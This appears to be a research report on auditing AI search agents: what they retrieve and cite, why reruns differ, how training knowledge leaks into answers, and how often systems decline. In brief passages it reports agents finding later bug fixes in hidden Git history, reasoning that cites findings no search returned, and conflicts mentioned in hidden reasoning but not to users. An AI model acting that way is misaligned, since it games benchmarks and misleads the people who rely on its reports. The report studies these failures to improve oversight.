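Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, with plain BM25 on their 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. It answered 85.0 percent correctly. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the same tools and made slightly more tool calls, but answered 27.5 percent correctly. Across all 423 questions in their suite, which also draws on three other benchmarks, GPT-6.1 Sol got 34 wrong. When the team gave it the supporting documents for those 34 questions, it answered 32 correctly.

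## Can an agent's search of a fixed corpus be audited and repeated?

An auditor can establish what an agent read in a versioned corpus if the operator kept a log of its searches. Rerunning the logged queries on the same version will usually return the same results. Asking the agent the same question again, however, often leads to different searches and sometimes to a different answer.

### Accessible, retrieved and cited documents

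The *accessible set* contains every document that the system could have reached when it answered. The *retrieved set* contains the documents that its searches returned in one run, and the *cited set* contains those named in the answer. When Search-R1 answered the perfume question, the accessible set was a whole copy of Wikipedia, the retrieved set was at most nine passages, and the cited set was empty because the model gave only a short answer.

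Normally every cited document is in the retrieved set and every retrieved document is in the accessible set, so an auditor can look for exceptions. If an answer cites a document that no search returned, the model may have reproduced the reference from its training data, fabricated it, or copied it from another document. If a search returned a document that isn't in the manifest, the system had a source that the operator didn't declare.

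Query autonomy affects these sets differently. Let S_V(q) be what the search tool returns for query q on corpus version V. Every result comes from V whatever the query says, so the accessible set is the same whether a program or a model writes q. In a fixed pipeline, the query is f(x) and the retrieved set is S_V(f(x)). An auditor who has the question, the program and the corpus version can compute that set years later without any record of the run. An agent that searches n times has the retrieved set

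R = S_V(q_1) ∪ S_V(q_2) ∪ … ∪ S_V(q_n)

where the model samples each query after reading the earlier results. The question and the corpus version no longer determine R, so the auditor needs to know the queries.

*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which Search-R1 was asked who would take the throne after the queen's death. The model first searched with the question's own words and got passages about the British succession. It concluded that it needed the name of Elizabeth II's heir apparent and searched again. If the first search had returned a passage naming Charles, the model might have stopped there with a smaller retrieved set.

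A fixed pipeline also needs a log if a model writes its queries, as in HyDE, because the model may word them differently next time. If no model writes the queries, anyone who knows the question can list in advance the documents that the pipeline will retrieve. An agent could retrieve any document in the corpus, whatever the question.

### How little of the corpus one run covers

In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, GPT-5's searches with the embedding retriever returned about 109 results per question from a corpus of 100,195 documents. Even if no document was returned twice, that is about 0.1 percent of the corpus. A complete list of the corpus therefore reveals very little about which documents GPT-5 used for a particular answer.

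The names of the retrieved documents can also mislead an auditor. The agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each result, so a document in the log may contain the answer without the model having read it. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5 percent of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer has it in the first 512 tokens.

When Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, the model opened an average of 1.85 per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.42 to 43.61 percent. A log should therefore record the exact text the model received, as well as the document it came from.

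The agents cited only some of the evidence documents they retrieved. GPT-5 cited 77.30 percent of them, and OpenAI's o3 cited 59.84 percent. Each question had an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which GPT-5 retrieved roughly 4.8 and cited 3.7, while o3 retrieved 4.5 and cited 2.7. Someone who had only o3's citations would miss about two in five of the evidence documents it found, and would learn nothing about the misleading documents it found.

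Models that cite more of the evidence they find are not necessarily more accurate. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B found about the same share of the evidence. Opus 4 cited 72 percent of what it found and gpt-oss-120B only 56 percent, but gpt-oss-120B answered 42.89 percent of questions correctly, compared with 36.14 percent for Opus 4.

### Why a citation does not show what caused the answer

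Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but they can't tell from it whether the model got the claim from that document. GPT-5 answered 26.18 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with no search tool, perhaps because it had seen the benchmark in training, as Chen and colleagues suggest. With search, it answered 70.12 percent correctly. If those include all the questions it answered correctly without search, GPT-5 could have given more than a third of its correct answers without documents, though it may have cited some for them.

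A document can also influence an answer without being cited. On the perfume question, the passage about Curious gave the model the name Britney Spears, which it used in its next query. An answer that cited only her biography would support the birthplace but omit the passage that led the model to the biography.

The operator of a closed corpus can test whether a document contributed to an answer by running the agent many times on the full corpus and on a copy without that document. If the answer is less common without the document, the document contributed to it. If the answer is equally common, the document may still have contributed to the original answer, because the agent could have found the same fact elsewhere when the document was missing.

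### Replaying the queries or running the agent again

A *replay* sends the logged queries to the same corpus version and compares the results with the log. It doesn't use the model that wrote the queries, so it still works after the provider withdraws that model. In a *rerun*, the agent gets the original question again and writes new queries.

A successful replay confirms that the search tool still returns the results recorded in the log. It can't show that the log is complete or what the agent would search for in another run, so a rerun that finds different documents doesn't mean the log was wrong.

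An auditor can also give the model the logged results and have it write only the answer again, so that any differences come from the writing. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models organise documents into a taxonomy, includes a similar comparison. Twelve models each ran three times on fixed input, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.43 percentage points on one measure and 2.07 on another. Scores varied more when agents had to find the documents themselves. These are average scores, which can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

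### Where the variation comes from

Most variation in an agent's queries comes from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output the same every time.

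In practice, a language model often doesn't give the same output when it is run again on the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this mainly to batching. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, since rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

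Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a search agent, a difference that small could change a query, the results it returns, and every later query.

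All 1,000 texts were identical when the software added numbers in the same order for any batch size. This software took 42 seconds for a test job that the standard software finished in 26. Hardware can matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size at temperature zero. Accuracy varied between combinations, but the variation almost disappeared when the models calculated with more precise, 32-bit numbers.

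The search tool's results can also vary between runs, though an operator can control this more easily. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, found that common approximate search methods could return exactly the same results on every run when the index and settings stayed fixed.

Rebuilding the index is riskier because it can change the results. In *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, Lin (2024) built indexes five times using HNSW, a widely used method that links similar vectors in a graph. On a collection of 14.9 million documents, the ranking score was 1.1 to 2.0 points below that of exact search, depending on the build. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), just shuffling the order in which documents entered the index raised accuracy on one collection by about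 two points on average.

An operator with a small corpus, such as one the size of BrowseComp-Plus, could avoid the problem by comparing every query with every vector. Lin found almost no difference in speed between this exact search and HNSW below 100,000 documents.

Even keyword search results can change when someone rebuilds the index. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, studied Lucene, a widely used search library that orders documents with equal scores by an internal number. Indexing with several processes at once can give a document a different number each time, which changes the order of tied documents. Sorting ties by the collection's own document identifiers fixes this but makes searches slower.

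Replacing the embedding model changes the results much more. Wang and colleagues compared three models on 5,000 documents and found that any two shared only 43 to 54 percent of their top 50 results on average. When they kept the model and enlarged a collection from about 7,920 to 9,900 documents, 80 percent of the old top 50 remained. A fifth of the enlarged collection was new, so this is the expected overlap if new documents were as likely to match as old ones.

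| Source of variation | Can it change a replay? | Can it change a rerun? | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | No | Yes | Set the temperature to zero |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | Slightly, when a model turns the query into a vector | Yes | Use software that ignores batch size, or more precise numbers |
| Rebuilt approximate index | Yes | Yes | Save the index, or use exact search |
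| Tied scores after rebuilding a keyword index | Yes | Yes | Sort ties by document identifier |
| New version of the agent's model | No | Yes | Keep the old model, if the provider allows it |
| New embedding model | Yes | Yes | Keep the old model and index |

### How much repeated runs differ

The best measurements on a fixed collection come from a working system that answers questions about product documentation. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran each of 739 questions through the system's agent ten times, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. The test set paired each question with a page that answers it. The agent found that page in 61.5 percent of runs. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4 percent of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9 percent.

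The answers varied too. Each question had ten answers, which make 45 pairs, for a total of 33,255 pairs across all the questions. A language model judged that the two answers differed in substance in 8,092 pairs, about 24 percent.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the first step at which the two runs in each of those pairs diverged. In 43.9 percent of the pairs, the runs first differed in their searches. The most common difference was how many queries the agent sent at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1 percent. For example, on a question about administrative reports, one run sent four queries and another sent three. These shares depend on how similar two queries must be to count as the same, and Gupta and colleagues tried only one set of thresholds.

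In another 18.0 percent of the pairs, only the final answers differed. These pairs included 185 with contradictory facts. Asked what a development sandbox is, the agent said in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and in another that they can, with caution. A list of queries would not explain this contradiction, but the retrieved passages might, because Gupta and colleagues matched runs by the wording of their queries, and similar queries can return different passages. Some of these pairs involved no search at all.

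The agent found the right page 61.8 percent of the time, the same rate as a system that searched only once. The agent's answers covered more of what each question asked (97.0 percent against 74.4 percent), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9 percent against 95.7 percent). GPT-4o did the grading, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

Reports based on the open web can differ much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times in one day. They measured the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of sources that both cited by the number that either cited. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, so two typical reports would share about two.

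The reports agreed more on what to discuss, with a median overlap of 0.12 in the companies, countries, products and other things they named. But the study covered only one question and one product, and Pykälä and Kaski could not separate differences in searching from differences in writing. An agent searching a closed corpus might also cite different sources each time if the question were this broad and many documents covered it equally well.

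### A log that someone else can check

Scientists have a similar problem when they use part of a database that keeps changing. The Research Data Alliance, an international community of researchers, developed a method for identifying exactly which data a study used. Rauber et al. (2016) list the method's original 14 recommendations. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) clarifies them and combines them into 12.

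The database keeps its old states and records when each change took effect. When someone selects data for a study, the database stores the query and the time, gives them a permanent identifier, sorts the results in a consistent order, and computes a hash of them. Anyone can later run the query on the data as they stood at that time and check that the results have the same hash. The database doesn't need to keep a separate copy of the results.

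Suppose the shop from the earlier example replaces its fixed pipeline with an agent, and each search the agent makes returns two documents. On 10 June, a customer asks, "My laptop came late and I've opened it. Can I still return it?" The shop logs the question, the model and its settings, the corpus version and the searches. The hashes are again invented and shortened.

| Time | Query | Results, in order | Hash of the results |
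|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | return opened laptop | Returns policy (7c09), warranty terms (5be2) | 91d3 |
| 14:02:11 | return period late delivery | Delivery times (d880), returns policy (7c09) | e04a |

The assistant says that the customer has 14 days to return the laptop, and cites the returns policy. In August, the customer complains. The auditor restores the June version of the corpus and sends the first query, which retrieves the returns policy and the warranty terms. Hashing their identifiers, "7c09, 5be2", gives 91d3, which matches the log. The results of the second query hash to e04a, which also matches, so the auditor has reproduced both searches.

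If the auditor had used the July version by mistake, the new embedding model might have put the warranty terms first. Hashing "5be2, 7c09" would not give 91d3, so the check would then fail. The log also lists the documents, so the auditor could see that only their order had changed. If the shop had since deleted the delivery document, the second check would fail and the log would show which document was missing.

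Unlike the original method, this log lists the results. Rauber and Parsons recommend avoiding queries that depend on similarity scores, because different software or hardware may calculate them slightly differently. Embedding search depends on such scores, so the query alone doesn't guarantee the same results. The list takes up little space, since a full SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and the hashes of GPT-5's 109 results would total about 3.5 kilobytes.

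The shop could also log each query's vector. The auditor could then replay the search on the saved index even if the company that provided the embedding model had withdrawn the model.

Scholarly research may need more detail, and Jaradeh and Auer (2025), in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, want an agent to link every statement to the exact query, a stable identifier for the source, and the reasoning step that justified using that source. But the reasoning may be missing. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, one run included written reasoning before the search, while another run on the same question included none.

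A dishonest operator could rewrite the log and compute new hashes to match. Sending an outsider a hash of the log at the end of each day would expose later changes, but not a search that the operator never logged.

### When a search finds nothing

An agent may accurately report that its search found no document on a subject even though the corpus contains one. Every BrowseComp-Plus question has evidence in the corpus, yet GPT-5 missed 21 percent of that evidence with the better retriever.

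Repeating the search helps less than it would if the runs were independent. In ten runs, the agent that Gupta and colleagues tested never found the right page for 30.6 percent of the questions. If each run had an independent 61.5 percent chance of finding the page, ten runs would miss it for fewer than 0.1 percent of questions. Runs that use the same model and retriever tend to miss the same pages, so repeated failures are not independent evidence.

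With a closed corpus, an auditor can check every document, including those the agent's searches missed. A program can establish that no extracted text contains the words "asbestos survey". But a document could describe such a survey in other words, or contain a scanned page that the extraction program couldn't read. Proving that no document covers the subject would require someone to read them all, or at least every one that could be relevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the carefully checked BrowseComp-Plus corpus may contain evidence that nobody labelled.

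### When the agent scans every file

The retrieved set is harder to define when an agent searches raw files from a command line. One grep command can scan all 100,195 documents but return only three lines to the model.

The lines a command prints are the natural definition of what the model read, but an answer can also depend on files from which no lines were printed. If the command prints nothing, the empty output shows that none of the files contains the search term. If the agent counts how many complaints mention a faulty battery and reports "412", the answer depends on every complaint in the collection, including those that don't mention one, so no short list of documents could support it.

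The log therefore has to contain each command, its exact output, and the corpus version. Logging commands fits the Research Data Alliance's method, since Rauber and Parsons count selecting files, or even opening one, as a query. Replay can also be more reliable than with embedding search, because an exact text match doesn't depend on similarity scores. For example, an auditor can rerun the battery count on the same files and get 412.

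Even with a fixed corpus, a repeated search can give different results. Programs that scan several files at once may print the matches in a different order each time, so the operator should sort them. A time limit may cut off a scan on a slow machine but not on a fast one. If the agent saves notes or writes small programs that it uses later, an auditor has to start from the same set of files and run all the commands in order.

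When a system first copies search results into a working folder, a log of what entered the folder would show an auditor which documents the agent's commands could have reached at each point in the run. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the folder stayed small even for very large collections.

### An open-web agent that saves every page

An open-web agent can also keep a good record of what it read by saving every search result and every page it opens, with timestamps. If a website later changes or disappears, an auditor can still check a citation against the saved text. Where the search provider's contract allows it, this archive may be a better record of what the agent read than many closed systems keep.

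But the archive contains only what the agent found, so an auditor can't use it to list the pages the agent could have found or to determine whether the agent overlooked better ones. Running the agent more times doesn't solve this. In the study by Pykälä and Kaski, each new report still mentioned many things that the earlier ones hadn't, with no sign of levelling off after ten runs.

An agent's queries to a live search engine can't be replayed reliably. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a test that sent 100 of an agent's queries to Google twice. The results differed more when the two searches were a week apart than when they were almost simultaneous.

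Rauber and Parsons also reject saved copies as a substitute for versioned data, mainly because copies waste storage and are cumbersome to manage. For an auditor, the bigger drawback is that a copy of the pages the agent selected omits everything else it could have selected.

The table shows what an auditor can learn about four designs, assuming the operator's records are complete and honest. The versioned corpora include the saved index and the software needed to search it.

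| What the auditor wants to know | Fixed pipeline, versioned corpus | Agent, versioned corpus, no log | Agent, versioned corpus, full log | Agent, open web, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the system have looked up a particular document? | Yes, from the manifest | Yes, from the manifest | Yes, from the manifest | Only if the agent found it |
| What text did the model receive? | Yes, by running the search again | No | Yes, from the log | Yes, from the saved pages |
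| Do the same queries return the same results? | Yes | No, because the queries are unknown | Yes, by replaying them | Only whether results have changed, not why |
| How much would another run differ? | The search should not differ, but the answer might | By running the agent several times | By running the agent several times | By running it several times, though the web may change meanwhile |
| Did the system miss a document that contradicts its answer? | Yes, by checking the corpus against the results | Only whether such a document exists | Yes, by checking the corpus against the log | Sometimes, but nobody can rule it out |

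## What reaches the answer from outside a closed corpus?

A closed corpus can meet at most half of Drexler's condition that information be absent "in both training and use", because the model that writes the answer can still state anything it learned in training. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly tells a customer that laptops have a 14-day return period. It may have read this in the returns policy, or it may have learned in training that European Union law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Even if the log shows that a search returned the policy, the number may have come from training.

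Researchers can measure how much parametric knowledge reaches the answer in several ways. Outside information can also come from a system's other tools, its memory, and files the operator overlooked.

### Answers with no search at all

When Chen and colleagues tested models on BrowseComp-Plus without a search tool, GPT-5 scored highest at 26.18 percent, followed by o3 at 19.52 percent. All the other models scored below 8 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.47 percent), GPT-4.1 (3.86 percent) and Opus 4 (2.42 percent). The team suspects that GPT-5 and o3 had trained on BrowseComp, but its only evidence is their high scores.

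A reader could not have used the models' stated confidence to spot the guesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 3.13 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 79 percent, so its stated confidence was high even though almost all its answers were wrong.

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines whether search agents find answers or confirm what they already know. It tested six newer open models on these questions without tools, and scores ranged from 19.7 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 44.5 percent for MiniMax M2.5. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right, so single attempts would have scored lower. Leaked questions are one possible reason for these scores, but the paper argues that a model with broad enough knowledge can also work out some answers from the clues without having seen the question in training.

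### Removing the evidence

An operator can extend the removal test from a single document to every document that supports an answer. If the model still gives the answer, the answer probably came from training. *LiveBrowseComp* ran this test on BrowseComp-Plus by deleting all the documents labelled as evidence and leaving the distractors. All six models did worse searching the remaining documents than with no search tool, averaging 6.2 percent of questions correct compared with 26.1 percent.

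The paper concludes that fruitless searching makes agents miss questions they could have answered correctly from memory. But the instructions may explain part of the drop. The prompt for the test without tools told models to make their best guess when unsure, whereas the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. An operator who wants answers only from documents would welcome a refusal when the search finds nothing.

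Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, recorded refusals and wrong answers separately. They ran each question twice, once with a full corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once after deleting the articles that supported the answer and filtering out any other passage that contained it. A correct answer in the second run could therefore only have come from the model. The table shows the results for 257 questions from Natural Questions. The last three columns don't add up to 100 because some runs ended without an answer.

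| Agent | Correct, full corpus | Correct, evidence removed | Wrong, evidence removed | Declined, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.5% | 5.1% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% | 4.3% | 79.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8% | 5.8% | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 0.4% |

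Without the evidence, Opus 5.5 kept more than three-quarters of its full-corpus score, while Qwen3-8B kept about a seventh. An operator who upgrades the model without changing the corpus may therefore get more answers from outside the corpus. The true shares from memory may be somewhat higher, because exact-string scoring missed some correct answers. However, these questions ask about public facts that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Models would be able to answer far less from memory about a company's private documents.

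About 65 percent of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage the search had returned. Such an answer would look to a customer or a hurried auditor as if it came from the corpus.

Removal tests are harder to interpret when the evidence is spread over many documents. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data systems, blanked out a piece of key evidence when the agent first reached it. The agents' diagnoses changed only modestly. The agents may have relied on memory or guesswork, or they may have found the same information elsewhere. The experiment also had no repeated runs with the evidence left in place, so it couldn't separate the effect of the removal from ordinary variation between runs.

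### Planting a different fact

The shop could instead change the return period to 17 days in a test copy of its policy. An assistant that answers "17 days" must have used the document, because nobody would guess that number. An assistant that answers "14 days" has probably relied on its training, unless another document still gives the old figure.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ran a harder version of this test. They chose 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models reliably answered correctly without documents. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, and the tested models received it with the question. The models usually gave the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the others. Across this test and two older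 ones, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document contradicted what the model had learned. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the part users see.

Earlier studies of the same question produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept the memorised answer 47 percent of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document 96 percent of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the 2024 study used fluent text written to support the false claim. The amount of text matters too. Models given 50 to 100 passages in one study fell back on the memorised answer less than 3.6 percent of the time. An operator who wants to know how a particular system behaves should therefore plant facts in documents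 that look like the system's own.

Both kinds of error can occur when a corpus contains the planted fact and the true one. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that came with two contradictory passages. The agent built on GPT-5 answered 3.2 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 58.4 percent when the passages agreed. The accuracy of three other agents fell by 36 to 61 percentage points. Agents often brought up the conflicting answers in the first tenth of a run, but some then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any doubt. Telling agents to be open about uncertainty often made them admit it more, but somewhat reduced their accuracy. The agents could also search the web, so the test measures how they handle a conflict, not how well a closed corpus confines them.

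### Asking about facts later than training

Asking about events after a model's training removes most of the help it gets from memory, without changing the corpus. *LiveBrowseComp* is a benchmark of 335 such questions, each depending on something published in the 90 days before the team built it, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or an earthquake. The team left out widely reported events, which models might pick up in later rounds of training. It also discarded any question that one of three human testers could solve within 30 minutes, and any that could be answered from older pages.

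Without tools, all 11 tested models scored below 2 percent on LiveBrowseComp. With web search, they scored between 28.0 percent (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2 percent (GPT-5.4), which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved 30 percent of the questions they tried from BrowseComp and 31 percent from LiveBrowseComp. Since the two were about equally hard for people, the models' lower scores on LiveBrowseComp suggest that memory contributed a good deal to their BrowseComp scores. But very recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find with the one search service that the agents used. LiveBrowseComp will also become less effective at ruling out memory, since models trained after May 2026 may have seen the facts it tests.

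A different problem arises when a fact the model remembers has since changed. *BlindToChange* (2026) points out that an agent will search for an update only if it suspects that its memory is out of date. If the shop's assistant is confident that the period is still 30 days, it may never open the policy that now sets it at 14 days.

### How often systems decline to answer

A system that answers only from its corpus should say so when the corpus lacks the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested whether three commercial products do this. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product, with one document for each of 1,000 questions. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer, and the team kept those questions as a test, asking each one three times.

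When the documents didn't contain the answer, Google's product still answered 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for OpenAI's and 16.7 percent for CustomGPT.ai's. Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, so going outside the documents would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test. When the products did answer, their overall accuracy was between 97.0 and 98.0 percent. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates. Google's result is still striking because its product had been told to decline such questions.

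Searching can make a model less willing to decline. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 unanswerable questions, which rest on a false premise, ask for something unknown or leave out a necessary detail. Ten models tried them with and without a tool for searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The best model with search declined for the right reason 42.9 percent of the time, and nine of the ten did worse with search than without it. Depending on the model, searching turned 20 to 67 percent of correct refusals into failures and corrected only 4 to 17 percent of failures.

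Models handled false premises best, since a document can contradict them, and missing details worst. The test is somewhat harsh because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and did not instruct them to refuse. Its questions are also ones that no corpus could answer. When an answer just happens to be missing from the corpus, a model has even less sign of the gap, because a retriever returns its top few passages whether or not any are relevant.

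A more open corpus doesn't necessarily help a model decline unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared two Wikipedia copies, a noisy collection and live web search. Web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions but lower accuracy in declining unanswerable ones.

### Tools, memories and leftover files

A closed corpus limits only the search tool connected to it. An agent that can also run Python on a machine with internet access can download any public page. To keep its BrowseComp-Plus tests closed, *LiveBrowseComp* had to turn off Google Scholar and Google Maps and bar the Python tool from the internet. Blocking such access at the network level is safer than telling the model not to use it.

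Memory from earlier sessions can bring back information from documents that the operator has replaced. Suppose the shop's assistant saved a note in May that laptops have a 30-day return period. In June, the manifest contains only the new policy, but the note still gives the old figure. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions about facts stored in an agent's memory. For 74 of them, the memory held both an outdated value and the current one. The model answered at most 19 of these correctly, although the text it received included both values. It answered nearly all of the other 26 correctly. The updates were invented, so the model's training may also have biased it against the current values.

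An operator can clear the memory between jobs, as Drexler suggested with checkpoint/restart, or keep it as part of the versioned corpus. If an agent needs its notes from one session to the next, versioning them at least lets an auditor see what they contained.

A collection meant to be frozen can also contain later material. For example, a full copy of a Git repository includes a hidden folder that may hold commits made after the chosen one. In 2025, researchers reported that agents in coding benchmarks could find the later fixes for their assigned bugs in the repository's history. An operator can prevent this by exporting only the files from the chosen commit.

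### Whether agentic search makes the gap wider

Replacing an agent with a fixed pipeline doesn't keep out parametric knowledge, because the same model still writes the answer. In the planted-fact test by Luo and colleagues, models given one document and no search tool still sometimes answered from their training.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, compared the two designs more directly. They built two collections of more than 6,000 documents with the same sentences and the same links between facts. One used real names, and the other replaced them with invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. The *knowledge advantage* is

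KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's score with real names and P_S is its score with invented ones. Since everything else matches, the difference measures how much the model gains from what it already knows. *MemoReason* (2026) explains why the match is important. If the invented questions differ from the real ones in other ways, a lower score may only mean that they are harder.

Without documents, the advantage was about 20 points. A single search increased it by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning, as in IRCoT, reduced it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. This suggests that a model that searches repeatedly depends less on memory than one that gets a single set of results. But the retriever also used a language model, whose knowledge may account for some of the advantage.

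When the models received all the necessary documents directly, they did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. Much of the advantage of real names therefore came from finding the documents. An agent can also use its memory to find documents, by searching for a name that no document has given it. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and for more than half of the queries it was in the model's own reasoning. Such searches can lead an agent to one-sided evidence, but an auditor can detect them in the search log when a name appears in a query but not in the question or any earlier result. A fixed pipeline that sends the user's question unchanged leaves no such trace when the model later answers from memory.

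More outside material can enter through the other routes as autonomy increases. Each additional tool is another possible connection to the outside, and an agent that works for days has more use for saved notes than a pipeline that answers one question and stops. Longer runs also give unsupported claims more chances to enter. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studied research systems in which several agents pass their findings to a coordinating agent. Some claims had no source, while others had one that an agent dropped along the way, so a reader of the final report could not easily tell the two apart.

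### What partly closes the gap

The simplest remedy is an instruction to answer "unknown" when the documents offer no support. When Chandradevan and colleagues added one, Opus 5.5 declined 21.4 percent of the Natural Questions items with missing evidence instead of 0.4 percent, and did no worse with the full corpus. The instruction keeps the system closer to the limits of its corpus but hardly makes it more reliable, because most of the answers it gave up were correct. Correct answers from memory fell from 41.6 to 22.2 percent, while wrong answers fell only from 52.9 to 50.6 percent.

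An operator can go further and accept an answer only if the model quotes a passage for each claim. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the search log but can't easily check that they support the claim, so the wrong answers that copied words from irrelevant passages might well have passed. Developers can also train a model to identify its evidence or refuse to answer, as *GRACE* (2026) does. That method has worked on small models but needs training questions with the key evidence already marked.

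A separate checker can judge whether the retrieved passages contain an answer and tell the agent when they don't. To see how much a perfect checker would help, Chandradevan and colleagues had the search tool report that it found nothing reliable whenever they had removed the evidence. The two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 83.7 percent of the time on average, up from 24.4 percent. The rate for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent, because they kept answering from memory. Search-R1 almost never declined, and in 72 percent of its wrong runs its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

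Real checkers make mistakes as well. With Qwen3-8B, a language-model checker reported a miss for 61 percent of the unanswerable items from Natural Questions and 71 percent of those from HotpotQA. It also wrongly reported a miss for 28 and 36 percent of the answerable ones. A checker that needed less compute and used only the retriever's scores raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 16 and 37 percent of the unanswerable items.

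All these remedies make a system rely more on its documents, including those with errors. A model that ignores its training will repeat the planted 17-day return period without comment. An operator who cares about accuracy as well as auditability may do better to let the model report the document's figure and note separately that it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

An evidence-only retriever such as T-Search returns passages word for word from the corpus, so they bring in no outside information, although its memory can affect which passages it finds. The reasons it adds to the passages could contain outside information, so a strict operator would remove them. If another model writes the answer, that model's parametric knowledge can still enter. Users who read the passages directly avoid this, but they have to work out the answer themselves and will often lack a passage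 that matters, since T-Search missed nearly half of the required evidence in its tests.

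## What does access to the open web add, and what does it expose?

A model can find only what someone put in a closed corpus, however well it searches. The open web has newer pages on far more subjects, and many users value that more than being able to list every source. But web access also lets strangers put text in front of the model, and it usually lets an outside company see the queries.

### Newer facts and unforeseen questions

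Up-to-date information is the easiest gain to demonstrate. Models could answer almost none of LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events from memory, but got many right with web search. Search results can also be newer than a test's answer key. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that one of its tests overstated the agent's errors because some of the expected answers were out of date. For example, the agent might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the test listed.

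The web also helps with questions nobody foresaw. The CMASS team found complete support for fewer than one in ten BrowseComp-Plus questions in a far larger collection assembled for another purpose. Those questions are unusually obscure, but ordinary customers ask unexpected things too. If someone asks the shop's assistant whether a laptop charger works in Japan, the policies on returns, warranties and delivery won't help, but a web search probably will.

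More material doesn't guarantee better answers, though. GPT-5 did better with Google than with one retriever over a closed corpus but worse than with another.

### Medical questions with and without the web

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions with web search on and off. Tongyi DeepResearch is an open agent from Alibaba, where some of the team work. The team also checked whether the pages the agent retrieved contained the answers to the test questions.

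| Question set | Search off | Search on | Questions whose answer the agent found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 |
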